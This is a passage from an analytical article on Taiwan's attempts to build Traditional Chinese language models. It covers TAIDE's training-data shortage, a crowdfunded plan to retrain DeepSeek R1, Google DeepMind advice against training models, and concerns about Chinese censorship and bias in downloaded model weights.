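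TAIDE, the state-backed project, was short of training data. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, opened an inquiry after a local research institute withdrew a Traditional Chinese model in October 2023, apparently because of controversial answers. The Control Yuan's *調查報告* found that the TAIDE team had been left to collect text on its own, without a systematic plan. The team had obtained only 58 training datasets from the public sector, two of which were complete on the government's open-data platform. The report criticised the digital ministry for failing to act and the cabinet for failing to coordinate. Because TAIDE was asking for the state's own documents, the shortage had little to do with Taiwan's size or the price of chips, and DeepSeek could not have fixed it.

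The attempt to build on R1 came from outside government. In early February 2025 Xue Liangbin (薛良斌), co-founder of the startup MeetAndy, proposed a Traditional Chinese version called "Freedom Gunpla R1". Voice of America's *中国AI模型三部曲* (2025) reports that the organisers planned to raise NT$35 million (about $1.07 million) from the public to pay for GPUs, electricity and fine-tuning. Xue argued that R1 was free and reasoned unusually well, and that retraining could replace its Chinese political values with democratic ones. Others could then use it to build applications and even robots for Taiwanese customers.

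The budget was reasonable. Spent entirely on GPUs at $2 an hour, it would have bought about 535,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what V3's pretraining took and nearly eight times what the small model above would need. Xue still put the chance of success at perhaps as little as 30%. It is unclear whether the project met its target or released a model. Perplexity's R1-1776 shows that the retraining was feasible, at least for a well-funded American company working mainly in English.

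In July 2026, 科技新報, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Taiwan was speeding up work on local generative models to protect its language and culture. This would have been less urgent if TAIDE had already met the need. In October 2023, Chien said he didn't want to find, three to five years later, that there was still no language model for Taiwanese education. Three years have now passed, and his October 2026 column, which is largely about education, mentions no such model.

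### Ed Chi's advice and the security warnings

Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, visited Taiwan in June 2025 and advised it to prioritize software and avoid devoting substantial resources to training models, Lin and Hsiao report in *DeepMind VP urges Taiwan to prioritize software over LLM training*. Chi's employer sells access to large models and would gain if Taiwan rented them instead of building its own, but the advice is sensible for anyone hoping to compete with the leading models. It applies less to adapting existing models, which costs about as much as a small software project and is arguably a form of one. Chien was also urging Taiwan to move from manufacturing to software that spring, so he and Chi seem to differ mainly over whether law and education deserve an exception.

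That exception is worth making only if a Taiwanese model answers Taiwanese questions better than a foreign model given the right documents. Chien said in 2023 that users could get passable local answers from ChatGPT by telling it they lived in Taiwan. Models have since become much better at using such context, which weakens his argument about convenience but not his concern about dependence on foreign providers.

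The Taiwanese government objects to Chinese models in particular and has banned public agencies from using DeepSeek. It is partly worried that questions typed into DeepSeek's own service may end up in China. Open weights largely solve this problem, because an agency could run the model on a server in Taiwan and keep its data there.

Censorship is harder to remove because it is in the downloaded weights. The July 2025 issue of the Investigation Bureau's magazine warned that people who search with DeepSeek may be immersing themselves in incomplete information. In the same issue, *中共對外宣傳戰新利器* (劉, 2025) placed Chinese reasoning models in a propaganda system that requires the media to obey the Communist Party. Retraining can restore answers about Tiananmen Square because engineers know to test for them, but biased omissions in an answer about, say, Taiwanese history are much harder to find.

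Starting from an American model avoids deliberate censorship by Beijing but not the influence of Chinese sources. The Chinese text used to train ChatGPT and its rivals came mainly from Simplified Chinese pages written in China, as 科技新報 noted. Taiwan will need a large supply of its own text to correct whichever model it adapts, and the Control Yuan found that the government had barely begun to provide that text.
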